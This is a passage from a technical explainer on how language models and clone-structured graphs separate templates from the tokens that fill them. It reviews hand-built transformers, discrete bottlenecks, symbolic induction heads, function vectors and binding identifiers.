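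A transformer trained on LIALT would have another disadvantage, unrelated to templates. During training, a next-token predictor learns to give low scores to tokens that never occur. *To See the Unseen* (2026) identifies this as a reason transformers struggle to copy unseen tokens into their answers, even when the task requires it. A small architectural change, adding an attention head that copies symbols from the input directly into the output, helps. The clone graph gets comparable help from its rebinding procedure, which starts by giving every token a small probability in every state. A fair comparison would either give the transformer a similar aid or use test tokens it had already learned to produce in other contexts.

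Pretrained transformers have the advantage of having seen their tokens before. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) tested older open models on a task much like LIALT's item retrieval. After worked examples, the model had to return the word at a fixed position in a list of random words. With lists of four, Pythia-12B returned the first word correctly 77.8% of the time and the last 90.1%, but the second only 22.4% and the third 29.7%. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern, with 40.0% for the second word and 33.8% for the third. The largest clone graph answered all its prompts for the second and third items correctly, but it had trained on exactly those operations, while the transformers had trained on general text and had to work out the task from the prompt.

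Niu and colleagues also found that Pythia models were worse at continuing a random sequence from earlier in the prompt when its tokens were rare in ordinary text. Rebinding in a clone graph treats all unseen tokens alike, so it should work equally well whichever one fills a slot. If pretrained transformers bind tokens to slots, they do so less consistently across tokens.

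## Can a transformer be built so that its templates can be read?

A researcher can read a clone-structured causal graph by following its transitions, but an ordinary transformer has no transition matrix to follow. One way round this is to write a transformer's weights by hand, as Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues did for a simple kind of pattern completion in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*. Another is to train a transformer whose internal vectors must pass through a limited set of codes, then draw a graph of those codes, as Dedieu, Lehrach and colleagues (2024) did in *Learning Cognitive Maps from Transformer Representations for Efficient Planning*.

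### Templatic generation

Smolensky and colleagues call their task *templatic generation*. The prompt gives one question with its answer, then a new question for the model to answer in the same pattern. For example, the question "the program was translated by a compiler" has the answer "translated (a compiler, the program)". Given "my big dog was chased by a small black cat", the model should write "chased (a small black cat, my big dog)". The template turns "x was V by y" into "V (y, x)". Its slots can hold phrases of any length, unlike a slot in a clone graph, which holds a single token.

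Most of their prompts use meaningless symbols, because a model that continues "twice a" with "a a" may have learned the meaning of "twice" in training. Every question and answer alternates between *delimiters*, which stay the same when the pattern is reused, and *constituents*, which change. The constituents of an answer all come from its question, and no symbol may occur twice within the same question or answer.

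These rules exclude some of the tasks in LIALT, the dataset of list and matrix operations used to test clone graphs. Writing every item twice would repeat symbols within the answer. Reversing P Q R S would require a different delimiter between each pair of neighbouring letters. For a prompt about dividing fractions, Smolensky and colleagues had to use several different division signs and brackets.

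The main example is a task called Swap, in which the answer swaps the question's two constituents. `Q` marks the start of a question, `A` marks the start of an answer, and `V` separates the constituents. The prompt begins with the question `Q B C V D E` and its answer, `A D E V B C`. It then gives a new question, `Q F G V J K L`, and a final `A` to start the new answer. The correct continuation is `J K L V F G`.

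### From rules to attention

Smolensky and colleagues wrote their solution as a *production system*, a classic design in symbolic AI. It consists of a list of rules, each with a condition and an action, that read and write a shared workspace. In their production-system language, PSL, the workspace is a row of cells, one for each symbol of the prompt. Each cell stores several variables:

- *symbol* and *position*
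- *region*, the question or answer that the cell belongs to
- *field*, the particular delimiter or constituent within that region
- *index*, which is 0 for the first symbol of a field and 1 for the rest

A rule updates every cell N for which some cell n meets its condition. For example, one rule applies when n is in the example's question and N is in the example's answer:

if symbol[n] = symbol[N], then field[N] := field[n]

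This gives the B in the answer the same field as the B in the question. When several cells n qualify, the rule normally uses the leftmost one.

A compiler then translates PSL into a second symbolic language, QKVL, named after the queries, keys and values of attention. An attention head compares a *query* computed at one position with a *key* computed at another, and their similarity determines how much of the other position's *value* it copies. The compiler turns a rule's condition into a query and a key, and its action into a value. For the rule above, the query contains the symbol at N, the key contains the symbol at n, and the value contains the field at n.

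A second compiler produces the numerical weights of a *discrete-attention-only transformer*. Each variable gets its own *register*, a block of the residual stream with one place for each possible value. The place for the current value holds a 1, and the others hold 0. By default there are 41 registers with 96 places each, so each cell is a vector of 3,936 numbers.

With this encoding, the dot product of a query q and a key k counts the variables on which they agree. The head attends only to a position where

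q · k / ‖q‖² = 1

which means that every variable in the query matches. If three of four variables match, the result is 0.75 and the position gets no attention, whereas an ordinary attention head would give it some weight. The network then adds twice the copied value to the cell and keeps only the largest entry in each register. An old field label has strength 1 and a new one has strength 2, so the new label replaces the old one.

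Each layer has one attention head and carries out one rule. The model has no multilayer perceptrons because the task only requires copying. The published program has 24 rules for parsing the prompt and 7 for generating the answer.

### The Swap prompt, step by step

Parsing gives each symbol a region and a field. For the Swap prompt, the result is:

| Region | Symbols | Fields |
|---|---|---|
| Example question | Q B C V D E | FQ F1 F1 FV F2 F2 |
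| Example answer | A D E V B C | FA F2 F2 FV F1 F1 |
| New question | Q F G V J K L | FQ F1 F1 FV F2 F2 F2 |
| New answer | A | FA |

Each cell's field starts as its position. The second Q marks the beginning of the new question. V occurs in both questions, so the program labels it a delimiter. B, C, D and E occur in the example's question and again in its answer, which identifies them as parts of constituents. Neighbouring symbols of a constituent then take the label of the first one. B is at position 2, so B and C both get the label 2, written F1 in the table for readability.

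The symbols in the new question's constituents occur nowhere else in the prompt, so the program can't assign them fields by matching symbols and uses the delimiters instead. F comes directly after Q, as B does in the example, so it gets the field F1. J comes directly after V, as D does, so it gets F2. G, K and L each take the field of the symbol to their left. This step binds the new strings F G and J K L to the template's two slots.

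An ordinary language model could not copy one step of the parsing exactly, because it cannot attend to later tokens. In that step, the program labels the V at position 4 a delimiter because another V occurs at position 16.

Generating the first symbol of the answer takes two lookups. The last symbol of the prompt has the field FA, so the program first looks up which field follows FA in the example's answer, and finds F2. It then finds the symbol that starts F2 in the new question, which is J.

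To continue within a field, the program finds the current symbol in the new question and copies the one after it, which gives K and then L. Smolensky and colleagues point out that an induction head does the same. After L, the field is complete, so the program returns to the example's answer, where FV follows F2. The new question has V in that field. The same procedure then produces F and G.

The lookup in the example's answer resembles an induction head that works on fields instead of symbols. It determines the order of the answer, while the lookup in the new question supplies the content, so an experimenter could change one without changing the other. Relabelling the fields of the example's answer so that F1 came before F2 would produce F G V J K L, with the same letters in a different order. Another rule handles delimiters that appear only in the answer, such as "was" and "by" when the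 template turns an active sentence into a passive one.

### What the construction proves

The hand-built network correctly answered all of the first 1,000 prompts in each of four test sets, including sets with new symbols, longer constituents and more constituents. This shows that attention can carry out templatic generation exactly, using variables and bindings that a researcher can inspect. Smolensky and colleagues stress that their result concerns computability, not learnability, so it leaves open whether training would ever produce such weights.

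The proof also applies to a modified transformer. Its attention is all-or-nothing, it can repeat a group of layers until nothing changes, and during generation it passes each cell's full final state to the next cell. A standard transformer starts each new position with only the chosen token. With these changes the design is very general, since Smolensky and colleagues prove that PSL can express any computable function.

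Smolensky and colleagues trained six networks from scratch on about 280,000 prompts, and these networks did poorly on new symbols. Each template in the prompts had one, two or four constituents, and each constituent had one, two or four symbols. The table compares the hand-built network with four of the trained networks. NanoGPT is a small GPT-style transformer, and Mamba is a sequence model without attention.

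| Network | Familiar kinds of prompt | New symbols | Seven symbols per constituent | Seven constituents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| NanoGPT | 99.97% | 0.7% | 69.1% | 22.5% |
| NanoGPT, attention only | 99.9% | 0.7% | 71.2% | 33.5% |
| Another transformer | 85.7% | 0.5% | 63.4% | 18.3% |
| Mamba | 91.4% | 1.4% | 0% | 7.4% |

NanoGPT learned the task almost perfectly, yet failed on more than 99% of prompts with new symbols. What it learned was tied to particular symbols, whereas the hand-written program treats all symbols alike. Removing the multilayer perceptrons did not hurt performance and improved it with seven constituents, which fits the idea that attention can perform most of the computation.

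Pretrained language models did better than this on random symbols, but far from perfectly. In September and October 2024, Smolensky and colleagues gave 12 of them 100 prompts each. GPT-4 answered 75% correctly, Llama 3.1 405B 60%, GPT-4o 57% and Llama 3.1 8B 5%. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

### Registers that don't look like registers

A trained transformer could run a similar program without having visible registers. Suppose two variables hold the numbers 3 and 5. A network with registers stores them as (3, 5). Another network could assign the direction (0.6, 0.8) to the first variable and (0.8, −0.6) to the second, and store

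3 × (0.6, 0.8) + 5 × (0.8, −0.6) = (5.8, −0.6)

Although neither number in the result is a 3 or a 5, both values can be recovered: the dot product with (0.6, 0.8) gives 3, and the dot product with (0.8, −0.6) gives 5. Smolensky and colleagues show that their matching and updating steps still work in this form if the directions are at right angles and have length 1. The hand-built network is therefore readable partly because its designers chose convenient coordinates. To read the same program in a trained network, a researcher would first have to find the directions.

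One way to avoid this search is to restrict the network during training. Smolensky and colleagues report that in 2023 Friedman and colleagues trained transformers with separate registers and all-or-nothing attention, then translated the weights into Python programs. This worked for simple tasks, but the networks performed poorly on long inputs, and the programs tended not to be concise.

### A discrete bottleneck

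Dedieu and colleagues left most of the transformer unrestricted. Their network receives a walk through a room as an alternating sequence of floor colours and moves. At each colour, the transformer computes a vector of 256 numbers from the walk so far. The *discrete bottleneck* then replaces this vector y with the nearest of 1,000 learned code vectors d₁, …, d₁₀₀₀:

code(y) = the k that makes ‖y − dₖ‖² smallest

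A small network predicts the next colour from the chosen code and the next move. It has no other access to the past, so the code must contain everything about the walk that is needed for the prediction.

After training, Dedieu and colleagues count how often each move leads from one code to another. They draw an arrow between two codes if its count is at least a set fraction of the largest count, usually a tenth. Codes play a similar role to clones, because one colour can have different codes in different places. Counting records only the transitions that occur, so it avoids the clone graph's large transition matrix.

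But the network doesn't use this graph to make predictions, so it can predict well even when the graph is wrong. Dedieu and colleagues showed this in rooms of 15 × 20 places with only four colours. They gave each graph to a standard shortest-path program and checked how often it found a shorter route than the one already walked.

| Network | Next colour correct | Shorter route found |
|---|---|---|
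| Ordinary transformer, no graph | 99.0% | 29.5% |
| Bottleneck, trained to predict one colour ahead | 98.9% | 6.6% |
| Bottleneck, trained to predict three colours ahead | 99.1% | 99.6% |

The network trained to predict one colour ahead gave the same code to different places with identical neighbours. This didn't hurt its predictions, but it created shortcuts in the graph that did not exist in the room. Predicting three colours ahead made the network give most of these places different codes. The ordinary transformer had no graph, so the researchers searched for routes by simulating random walks with it. When they found a shorter route, it was still about 17 times as long as the best one on average.

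Dedieu and colleagues also tried four parallel bottlenecks, each with its own 1,000 codes. This made training faster, and in some environments only the networks with four bottlenecks learned the task. The four codes mostly duplicated one another rather than forming a factorised state, in which separate codes represent separate facts. A factorised state would ease the scaling problem of clone graphs. In the large rooms, a simple classifier could predict each code from the other three with 85% accuracy, compared with 0.1% if the codes had been independent.

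### The bottleneck on GINC

Dedieu and colleagues also trained their network on GINC, the synthetic text with five hidden concepts. With a single bottleneck and a target of five tokens ahead, the graph of its codes had five clusters, one for each concept, like the graph that Swaminathan and colleagues learned. This table gives the share of correct answers with no examples and with 64:

| Tokens per example | Examples | LSTM | Transformer | Four bottlenecks | One bottleneck |
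|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.426 | 0.502 | 0.426 | 0.284 |
| 3 | 64 | 0.377 | 0.651 | 0.676 | 0.646 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.692 | 0.805 | 0.777 | 0.656 |
| 5 | 64 | 0.758 | 0.880 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.878 | 0.888 | 0.915 | 0.858 |
| 10 | 64 | 0.890 | 0.911 | 0.941 | 0.956 |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy once the prompt contained enough examples. With ten tokens per example, the larger clone graph was still slightly more accurate, at about 0.97. With three tokens per example, adding examples made the bottleneck networks much more accurate but made the clone graph less accurate. Both kinds of model learned a readable graph with one cluster per concept, so models that use their prompts quite differently can produce similar graphs.

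GINC does not test binding, because all its tokens and concepts are familiar. For that, Dedieu and colleagues needed a different task.

### New colours in a familiar room

Every room in the experiment has the same layout of 6 × 8 places, divided into four groups. All the places in a group have the same colour, and each room's four colours come from a set of 30. In the template account, the layout is the template and the four groups are its slots. There are 657,720 possible rooms, and the networks were trained on at most 10,000 of them before being tested on walks through new ones.

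| Training rooms | Transformer, next step correct | Bottleneck, next step correct | Bottleneck, shorter route found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 42.6% | 38.0% | 3.8% |
| 1,000 | 86.4% | 56.8% | 11.5% |
| 2,000 | 97.7% | 86.8% | 69.0% |
| 5,000 | 98.5% | 97.4% | 96.4% |
| 10,000 | 98.5% | 97.7% | 97.0% |

With 5,000 or more training rooms, the bottleneck network predicted new rooms almost as well as the ordinary transformer, and its graphs of those rooms were nearly perfect. With 1,000 or 2,000 rooms it did considerably worse, so in this experiment getting a readable graph required more varied training data.

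However, the networks only had to predict the ranks of the colours, which made the binding problem easier. Suppose the colours are numbered from 1 to 30 and the four groups have colours 7, 22, 3 and 15. Once the walker has seen all four, the correct labels are 2, 4, 1 and 3. Any four colours in the same relative order give the same labels, so the 657,720 rooms reduce to 24 arrangements of ranks. A network that had learned all 24 could handle a new room by ranking its colours and retrieving the right arrangement.

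Another experiment by Dedieu and colleagues suggests that the network did something like this. They trained it on 5,000 rooms in which the lowest colour was never in the first group, the second lowest never in the second group, and so on, which leaves nine of the 24 arrangements. On new rooms, the network was right 98% of the time when every group followed the rule, 57% when one group broke it, and 46% when all four did. A network with freely fillable slots should also have been accurate on the rooms that broke the rule, since they had the usual layout and differed only in which rank went with which group.

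### Where the template and the binding are

| Model | Template | Binding |
|---|---|---|
| Clone-structured causal graph | Transition matrix and clone structure, fixed after training | Emission matrix, updated for each prompt |
| Hand-built transformer | Order of fields in the example, worked out from the prompt | Field labels on the symbols of the new question |
| Transformer with a discrete bottleneck | Trained weights, with a graph drawn from the codes | Mostly in the codes, after the transformer has converted colours to ranks |

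The hand-built transformer's weights contain a general procedure for finding a template in an example, but no particular template. The network can therefore follow new patterns, whereas a clone graph needs a stored path for each one. But because it has no stored templates to retrieve, the network could not respond to "flip the list" unless it was also given an example. A trained clone graph can respond to the instruction alone. The hand-built transformer therefore demonstrates slots and binding, but not the part of the template account in which a model learns patterns during training and later selects one.

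Its bindings also differ from those of a clone graph. Labelling J K L as F2 changes no weights, and the program copies the letters from their places in the prompt when it needs them. This is close to what Swaminathan and colleagues conjectured about transformers. Each string keeps its own region label, so the example and the new question can fill the same slot with different strings, whereas two lists in a clone graph can compete for a slot.

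The bottleneck network stores its template during training, but it separates the template from its fillers less cleanly. The code has to determine the rank of the next colour, so the same place generally needs different codes when the groups have different ranks. Similarly, a clone graph without rebinding needs separate states for each new filling of a pattern.

Dedieu and colleagues considered making the bottleneck even more like a clone graph by reserving a set of codes for each colour. They decided against it because two rooms with different colours would then share no codes, so the network could not transfer what it had learned about the layout. They expect that clone graphs would also struggle with the new rooms unless a separate algorithm, such as rebinding, changed the colours that their states emit.

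## Do pretrained language models separate a pattern from the tokens that fill it?

A transformer's weights can be written by hand so that it keeps a pattern separate from the tokens that fill it. Pretrained language models learn their weights from text, so only experiments can show whether they do something similar. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) tests this directly, mainly on Llama-3.1 70B, which has 80 layers of 64 attention heads each.

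Their main task has two rules. Under ABA, the third token of an example repeats the first, and under ABB it repeats the second. A prompt contains two complete examples and the first two tokens of another. With slashes in place of line breaks, one prompt looks like this:

`iac ^ ilege ^ iac / ptest ^ yi ^ ptest / ks ^ ixe ^`

Both examples follow ABA, so the answer is ks. After two ABB examples, the answer would be ixe. The tokens are drawn at random from the model's vocabulary, and the examples within a prompt have no tokens in common, so associations between particular tokens don't help. Psychologists used patterns of this kind in 1999 to study rule learning in seven-month-old infants.

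Literal induction doesn't help either, because the prompt ends with a caret and the five earlier carets come before ilege, iac, yi, ptest and ixe, none of which is the answer. Llama still answered 95% of 2,000 prompts correctly. Picking one of the two tokens in the unfinished example at random would score 50%, so Llama must have used the complete examples to work out the rule.

### Three kinds of attention head

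Yang and colleagues propose that three kinds of attention head solve the task in sequence. The heads work with each token's *role*, which is its part in the rule, A or B.

*Symbol abstraction heads* are in the early layers. At the last token of each complete example, such a head compares that token with the two before it and finds the match. It then copies the match's position in the example, not the token. The first position means role A and the second means role B. In the prompt above, the unrelated tokens iac and ptest therefore get the same label.

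*Symbolic induction heads*, in the intermediate layers, act at the final caret, where the model has to predict the next token. They attend to the last token of each complete example and copy its role. Their output predicts that the next token will have role A, without specifying the token.

*Retrieval heads*, in the later layers, find the token with role A in the unfinished example and copy it, which gives ks.

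The hand-built network of Smolensky and colleagues similarly uses one lookup to find the next field and another to find the symbols in it. The idea for symbol abstraction heads came from the Abstractor, a modified transformer whose attention compares tokens but passes on learned labels instead of information about the tokens. Llama has no such restriction, so if it has heads like this, they formed during training.

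### Prompts that separate a role from a token

To find these heads, Yang and colleagues needed to change a token's role without changing the token. They did this with pairs of prompts that use the same tokens in a different order:

| Rule | First example | Second example | Unfinished example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | iac ilege iac | ptest yi ptest | ks ixe | ks |
| ABB | ilege iac iac | yi ptest ptest | ixe ks | ks |

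In both prompts, the complete examples end in iac and ptest, and the answer is ks. Only the roles differ. Suppose a researcher copies an activation from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt. The answer should stay ks if the activation carries only the identity of a token, but if it carries the role, the model should apply ABB to "ks ixe" and answer ixe. Because ixe is not the right answer to either prompt, the patch can't have copied it over as a finished answer.

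Another pair of prompts uses the same rule but swaps the two tokens in the unfinished example, so one prompt ends in "ks ixe" and the other in "ixe ks". Under the ABA rule, the answers are "ks" and "ixe", respectively. Here, an activation that carries the retrieved token changes the answer, but one that carries only the role does not.

The effect of a patch is

s = [f\*(new) − f\*(old)] − [f(new) − f(old)]

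where f gives the model's scores for the two answers before the patch, and f\* gives them afterwards. Say the scores before the patch are 12 for ks and 9 for ixe, and the scores afterwards are 11 and 10. The difference goes from −3 to −1, so s = 2, even though the model still answers ks. A positive value therefore shows that the activation has an influence, but not that the answer changed.

### What the heads do

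Patching the outputs of whole layers had effects where the proposal predicts. Role information mattered in the early layers at the last token of each complete example, and in the intermediate layers at the final caret. Token information mattered in later layers, also at the final caret.

Yang and colleagues then patched each of the 5,120 heads separately, using a significance threshold that kept the chance of any false positive below 5%. Relatively few heads passed, and there was little overlap between the three kinds. The strongest single heads had effects of roughly 0.5 for symbol abstraction, 1 for symbolic induction and 1.2 for retrieval. An effect of 0.5 multiplies the odds of the new answer over the old one by about 1.6, so the model seems to spread each stage over several heads.

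The heads' attention patterns also matched the proposal. Symbol abstraction heads attended from the last token of an example to its first token under ABA and to its second under ABB. Symbolic induction heads attended from the final caret to the last tokens of the complete examples, and retrieval heads attended to whichever token of the unfinished example was the answer. The attention patterns of symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads were sharper in the second example than in the first.

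A comparison of the heads' output vectors addresses what they represent. If a head represents roles, its outputs should be similar whenever the role is the same, whatever the token. If it represents tokens, they should be similar whenever the token is the same. This table gives the correlation between the measured similarities and each of these ideal patterns:

| Head type | Role pattern | Token pattern |
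|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Symbolic induction | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval | 0.11 | 0.35 |

The role heads' outputs retain some information about token identity, so Yang and colleagues write in the first version of their paper that the model probably performs only an approximate version of the three stages. However, a linear classifier trained to identify the role from these outputs on one set of tokens was correct on entirely different tokens 98.6% of the time for symbol abstraction heads and 98.1% for symbolic induction heads. So part of each output vector represents the role in much the same way for every token.

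The roles described as "abstract variables" may just be positions. In both rules, the first token has role A and the second has role B, so a label for either token's role can't be told apart from a label for its position. Symbolic induction heads also find the right earlier token mainly by its position. Yang and colleagues checked this with longer rules such as ABCB, where the position and the preceding role give different predictions. The vectors that determine where these heads attend matched the position (correlations of 0.63 and 0.73) much better than they matched the preceding role (0.33 and 0.29). The heads could therefore be passing on an instruction such as "copy whatever is in the first position". That is enough for a template with slots, since a slot is also a position that any token can fill.

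The last test disabled heads in order of patching effect, strongest first. The probability of the right answer soon fell to zero for all three kinds of head. When Yang and colleagues instead started with the heads that had the weakest effects in the same layers, they had to disable almost all of them to lower the probability as much. The model therefore needs the heads with strong effects for the task, but the probability of the right answer doesn't show whether it also needs some of them for almost everything else it does.

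### Function vectors

The symbolic induction heads turned out to be mostly heads that researchers already knew from other work. A *function vector* is a vector that represents a task, such as giving a word's opposite, and makes a model perform that task when added to its activations. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, construct one as follows:

1. Run the model on many prompts that demonstrate the task, and average each attention head's output at the last token.
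2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that they no longer demonstrate the task.
3. Insert the average output of one head at a time into the shuffled prompts, and measure how much it raises the probability of the right answer.
4. Select the heads with the largest effect across all tasks, and add up their average outputs for this task.

For GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, Todd and colleagues selected only ten heads. When given single words without any examples, the model performed the intended task 5.5% of the time. Adding the function vector about a third of the way through the layers raised this to 57.5%. Llama 2 70B improved from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures are averages over six tasks and include only words that the models handled correctly when given ten examples.

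The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. When prompted for what a word usually means, GPT-J gave the word's opposite 0.3% of the time without the antonym vector and 67.7% of the time with it. Adding the vector in late layers had much less effect, which suggests that the vector starts a procedure that later layers carry out. In the template account's terms, the vector seems to select a pattern, and the rest of the network applies it to whatever word is in the prompt.

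In the first version of their paper, Yang and colleagues report that a head's effect as a symbolic induction head correlates with its contribution to function vectors at r = 0.82, but with ordinary induction at only r = 0.13. The extended version gives similar values, 0.86 and 0.11. They measured ordinary induction by repeating a sequence of 50 random tokens and checking how strongly each head attended from a repeated token to the one that had followed it the first time.

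This result partly answers a question left open by Olsson and colleagues, who found individual heads that copy literally and also match more abstract patterns. They suggested that an induction head might copy literally when it reads tokens directly, and match abstractly when earlier layers have made those tokens more abstract. Symbolic induction heads match abstractly as they described, but in Llama few of them are strong literal copiers. Symbolic and literal-copying heads could still have a common origin. Yang and colleagues note that Yin and Steinhardt, in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found that function-vector heads often develop out of induction heads.

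Function vectors are not fully abstract, since they can change with the format of a question even when the concept stays the same. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted them for the same concept from open-ended and multiple-choice questions and found that the two sets of vectors were nearly orthogonal. They also found that other attention heads represented the concept more consistently across formats, but these were not the heads that drove the model's answers.

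This is a serious problem for the idea that function vectors represent pure concepts, but a smaller one for the template account. A clone graph's template for reversing a list includes the brackets, so it would also need a separate path for each format. The template account requires a template to keep working when its fillers change, and changing the format doesn't test that.

### Does the circuit retrieve a template?

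The three stages correspond fairly well to the parts of the template account:

| Template account | Three-stage circuit |
|---|---|
| Template | The rule, which symbol abstraction heads work out and symbolic induction heads carry to the unfinished example |
| Slot | A role, A or B |
| Binding | The link between role A and ks, which retrieval heads follow |

The correspondence between Llama and Swaminathan and colleagues' model is weakest for the template. Their model learns its templates in training and can only choose among them. On the ABA task, Llama can compute the rule by comparing tokens in the prompt, so a general ability to detect repetition would be enough, without a stored ABA pattern. The patching results show that Llama separates the rule from the tokens, but not that it retrieves a stored rule.

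Binding is also a weak point, because Yang and colleagues did not test it separately. The proposal requires a token's vector to contain both the token and its role, so that a retrieval head can search for the role and copy the token. Yang and colleagues assume that the model adds the two together, as other researchers had found for pairs of words.

Retrieval from a store is more plausible for the verbal analogies that Yang and colleagues tested, such as "rich : poor, fearful : brave, energetic :", where the answer is "idle". Nothing in the prompt defines antonyms, so the model must have learned the relation in training. In 88.4% of antonym problems and 77.0% of synonym problems, Llama chose the right word over the one that the opposite relation would give. Yang and colleagues found the same order of stages here, with role information in early and intermediate layers and the retrieved word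 in later ones.

But the heads involved differed between relations. A head's effect as a symbolic induction head for antonyms correlated negatively with its effect for synonyms (−0.63), whereas the correlation between ABA and ABB was 0.54. So the three stages look more like a general procedure, implemented by partly different heads for different relations, than a single mechanism for every pattern.

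Fetching a token isn't always enough, either. Another task replaces one letter of a three-letter string with the next or previous letter of the alphabet. Given "w x y", the model has to produce "w x z", and z does not appear in the original string. The multilayer perceptrons had most of their effect after the retrieval heads had acted. The model seems to fetch the y and then compute its successor. A clone graph has no equivalent of the second step, because its slots emit their tokens unchanged.

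Wessel, in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, traced the three stages in three model families as the number of examples grew. The circuit was working before the models became accurate, and the effect of individual heads grew by as much as eightfold between one example and ten. Patching between prompts with different numbers of examples raised accuracy from 1% to 56% on prompts with no examples and from 17% to 88% on prompts with one. A companion abstract, *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit*, adds that patching the induction stage worked even between prompts that shared no tokens.

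Injecting a scaled function vector into a prompt with no examples raised accuracy to as much as 86%, provided the retrieval stage was intact. Wessel concludes that the weights already contain the mechanism for following such rules before the model sees any examples. If so, the circuit is closer to the template account, because the prompt activates something learned in training. But the result doesn't show whether the weights contain the two rules themselves or only a general procedure for applying any rule of this kind.

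*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports heads with the same properties in a small trained network, so the mechanism doesn't require a huge model or ordinary text.

### Kim's double dissociation

Kim makes the stronger claim that separate mechanisms handle task type and particular pairings. The evidence is a *double dissociation*, a neuropsychology term for two interventions that each disrupt a different ability and spare the other. In Kim's patching experiments, the task type, such as naming a food instead of a sport, transferred in 100% of trials, and particular pairings transferred in 62%.

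These percentages are not comparable because the two experiments count success differently. The task type counts as transferred if the model's probabilities shift towards a category of about 50 words, whereas the pairing counts only if the exact word becomes the model's top prediction. For example, a patch that raised the total probability of food words from 1% to 5% would count as transferring the task type, even if the model still answered "tennis". Many of the failed pairings might also have counted as successes by that standard.

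The interventions also differ in how much they replace. The patch for the task type replaces the output of a single late multilayer perceptron, while the patch for pairings replaces everything in the residual stream after a given layer, including what earlier perceptrons have added. To show a double dissociation, Kim would also have to report whether patching the perceptron leaves the pairings unchanged and whether patching the residual stream leaves the task type unchanged. The pairing experiment can't show the second of these because both of its prompts are about sports. Yang and colleagues' design is much better for this purpose because they applied the role test and the token test to the same heads at the same position and measured both effects on the same scale.

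Kim analyzed 11 failures, all from one model, OPT-1.3B. The model gave an answer from the wrong example in eight of them and never gave the answer it would have given without examples. Kim concludes that models fail because they attend to the most recent example, not because prior knowledge overrides the prompt. But with zero such cases out of 11, prior knowledge could still cause up to about 28% of failures (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Kim also counts copying from any wrong example as "recency bias", even if that example wasn't the latest.

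Kim reports contradictory results on whether prior knowledge helps. In one passage and its table, pairings succeeded in 83.3% of cases with strong prior knowledge and 41.7% with weak prior knowledge. A later passage reverses the two figures, and Kim bases practical advice on the reversed version. Kim describes a sample of 24 pairs, with the strong and weak groups taken from the top and bottom quarters. Each group would then have six pairs, and no whole number of successes out of six gives 41.7%.

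Patching by task type alone gave a more convincing result. In eight transformers, patching in a late perceptron's output from another prompt with the same task preserved on average 113.8% of the benefit of the examples, while patching from a prompt with a different task preserved 0.9%. (Values above 100% mean that the patch strengthened the effect.) So these layers carry information about the task that isn't tied to one pairing. That information could still be quite shallow, because a vector that only made all sports words more likely would pass the test without representing a pattern or its slots. Todd and colleagues examined this possibility for function vectors and found that the vectors often encode the likely output words, but that this information alone couldn't reproduce the vectors' effect.

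### Binding identifiers

Studies of pairs and lists give more direct evidence about how models link tokens. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) told models that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob in the capital city of Thailand, then asked which city Bob lives in. To answer "Bangkok", the model has to link Bob to Thailand rather than France.

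They propose that the model gives each pair a *binding identifier*, a vector that marks its two members as belonging together. Alice and France get one identifier, and Bob and Thailand get another. The model adds the identifier to the vector for the word:

vector at the country = f(country) + b(k)

Here k is the number of the pair. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose identifier matches Bob's.

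If this is right, swapping only the identifiers should make the model mix up the pairs. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two identifiers by subtracting the activations of first countries from those of second countries and averaging over many prompts, which cancels out the particular countries. They added this difference to the first country's activation and subtracted it from the second's. They did the same for the people. This table gives the accuracy of LLaMA 30B:

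| Change | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Swap the countries' identifiers | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Swap the people's identifiers | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Swap both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Swap both, with random vectors | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The near-zero accuracy shows that the swaps made the model consistently wrong. A patch that merely damaged the model's memory would have produced random answers, with accuracy around 50%. Swapping both sets of identifiers restored the right answers, because each person again matched the right country. These results are strong evidence that the link is separate from the words it connects.

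The identifiers don't simply record where a word is in the text. When Feng and Steinhardt changed the position information to swap the two people, or the two countries, the model's answers hardly changed. Identifiers from one task also worked in others, and the mechanism appeared in every sufficiently large Pythia and LLaMA model. On one question-answering task, however, the model used a different method, which Feng and Steinhardt call "direct binding".

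To specify a slot in this text, a model needs to represent both which pair a word belongs to and whether the word is the person or the country. An identifier gives only the pair. Alice shares an identifier with France, which plays a different part in the sentence, but not with Bob, who plays the same part. The ABA circuit needs a label for the part a token plays. Yang and colleagues borrow the idea that the model adds such a label to the token's vector, but a label for the pair and a label for the part could work differently.

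### Three ways to find a bound token

Experiments with only two or three pairs can make binding look simpler than it is. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested lists of up to 20 groups and found three mechanisms. The *positional* mechanism finds the answer by its group's place in the list, such as "the second group". The *lexical* mechanism finds it through the group that contains the word in the question. The *reflexive* mechanism uses a pointer to the answer word itself.

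To tell the mechanisms apart, Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied the residual stream at the last token from one prompt into another, just before the layer where the model retrieves its answer. The original prompt says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. The other prompt says that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks what Ann loves. After the copy, each mechanism leads to a different answer in the original prompt:

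| Mechanism | What the copied activation carries | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | "The second group" | jam |
| Lexical | "The group with Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to "pie" | pie |
| None of these | Nothing relevant | tea |

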